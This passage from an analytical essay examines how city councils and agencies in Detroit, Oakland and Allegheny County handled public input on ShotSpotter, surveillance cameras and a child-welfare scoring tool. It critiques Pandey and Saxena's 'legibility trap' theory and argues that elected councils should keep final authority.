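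The council had unusually useful figures, which showed that police responded to 24,225 alerts in 2024 and 2025, found shell casings after just over 12 percent of them, and aided a victim after less than 1 percent. Opponents cited these numbers as evidence of waste. But even half of 1 percent would be about 120 people, and a mother told the council that her seven-year-old son would have died without an alert. To settle the matter, members would have needed to know how many victims would have received help just as quickly through an emergency call.

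In May, Councilmember Mary Waters asked for a list of wrongful arrests and lawsuits involving ShotSpotter, but nobody had produced one by the day before the vote. The company does not tell even the police where the microphones are. An overseer would need those locations to find out whether the microphones are concentrated in Black neighbourhoods.

Still, if one member who voted for the extension had voted against it, Detroit would have turned the system off. Tate, who had backed face recognition in 2020 and had supported ShotSpotter until this vote, voted against the extension because the company would not lower its price. A member who had opposed the expansion in 2022 voted for the extension.

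### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena attribute the failures in all three places to what they call the legibility trap. They take the idea from the political theorist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories that officials can administer. Pandey and Saxena argue that an agency can be held accountable only for what it has recorded, and that it chooses the categories for its records before anyone speaks. These might be attendance, topics and suggestions. The objections that would constrain the agency most, such as a demand not to build the system, do not fit those categories, so officials omit or soften them.

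A parent at a hypothetical meeting might say "You should not score families for being poor". If the official's form has a box for "concerns about data", the minutes might read "Attendees raised concerns about data on income". The county can then promise to keep the income data secure and report that it has responded. Pandey and Saxena think friendlier meetings and more detailed records will not help, because nobody in this example has lied or acted in bad faith. They would make the same criticism of consultative design projects that record people's preferences about a system but not their opposition to it.

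They support the claim with a close reading of 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and meeting records. For each one they noted whose voice appears, how the text describes public input and official decisions, where it places the input, and what it leaves out. They counted something as missing only if a community document, testimony or other advocacy record showed that people had said it. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion, but they published no figures on how often they agreed. Most of the differences were about the boundary between how a document describes input and what it omits, and the trap depends on that distinction.

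The method suits Allegheny best. The county's documents record six meetings but not a single parent's opinion, a gap that anyone can check. The documents cannot show what would have happened if those opinions had been recorded, or what officials discussed elsewhere. Pandey and Saxena chose not to interview officials because they wanted to study the record rather than people's beliefs about it. The county says it sought input, explained its use of data and had outsiders examine the tool, but it could have done all this without asking whether poverty should count.

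Their Detroit evidence is weaker. They say that Petty's criticism becomes a mere preference in the official document itself, but their source for the hearing is a report by the radio station WDET, and a journalist chose which of Petty's and Tate's sentences to print. The full council record might contain a better answer to Petty, or none.

Oakland's records from 2025 and 2026 do not fit the claim that agencies filter out refusal. The city published residents' comments telling the council to vote no on the cameras. The commission's formal objection is also an official document, because the ordinance lists "reject" among the recommendations the commission may make. This supports part of the theory, since Oakland had already made refusal one of its categories. But the council read the refusal and still approved the contract 7–1.

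The theory is also hard to disprove. Pandey and Saxena say one case would refute it, a design process that gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They count a law that gives people power as a partial escape from the trap, and officials breaking that law as the trap reappearing at a higher level. Their practical advice holds up better than the theory. They recommend that agencies publish any demands that a system not be deployed, that the agency bear the burden of proof, and that cities fund independent reviewers.

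Pandey and Saxena also argue that speaking repeatedly without getting a real answer is itself harmful, because it wears away people's sense that they can address the state at all. Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of campaigning, and the resignations in Oakland and the withdrawal of Amsterdam's Participation Council suggest that she is not unusual. But losing a vote is different from being ignored, so Waters's unanswered question about wrongful arrests is a clearer example of this harm than the 5–4 vote, which the losing side came close to winning.

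### Why elected councils should keep the final say

A body like Oakland's commission could be given a veto, but a few of its members could then overrule a council chosen by the whole city. In June 2026 the commission had five members, so three would have been a majority at a meeting. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, but they can remove a council member who buys too many cameras or refuses a system that might have saved someone's life.

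People who come to hearings are not a fair sample of residents either. The 200 who signed up to speak in Oakland had the time and strong views, and even they disagreed. In Detroit, opponents of ShotSpotter included long-standing residents and civil liberties groups, while a youth violence prevention group spoke in favor of it. Two members of the city's civilian police oversight board took opposite sides. If a rule required "the community" to consent, somebody would have to decide which of these people speak for it.

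Pandey and Saxena would reply that this puts too much trust in the state. They argue that a hearing can make it look as if people whom the police already watch closely have agreed to the surveillance. A majority may also accept wrongful stops that mostly happen to other people. This is a strong objection to deciding everything by vote, and it is the reason for rights that a court can enforce and for outright bans such as Oakland's. It is a weaker argument for a commission veto, because appointed volunteers can also overlook a minority.

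Councils have a good claim to the final decision only if they actually make it. Detroit's council approved the ShotSpotter extension in 2022 before the public could read the report, and in 2026 it voted on the last day of a contract, while a member's question was still unanswered. The council could refuse to consider any contract until the report has been public for 14 days and the police department has answered members' questions in writing. It could also amend the ordinance so that a contract approved without the report is void, as a contract awarded without proper bidding can be. Elected members would keep all their power, and the police would have a reason to publish the report on time.
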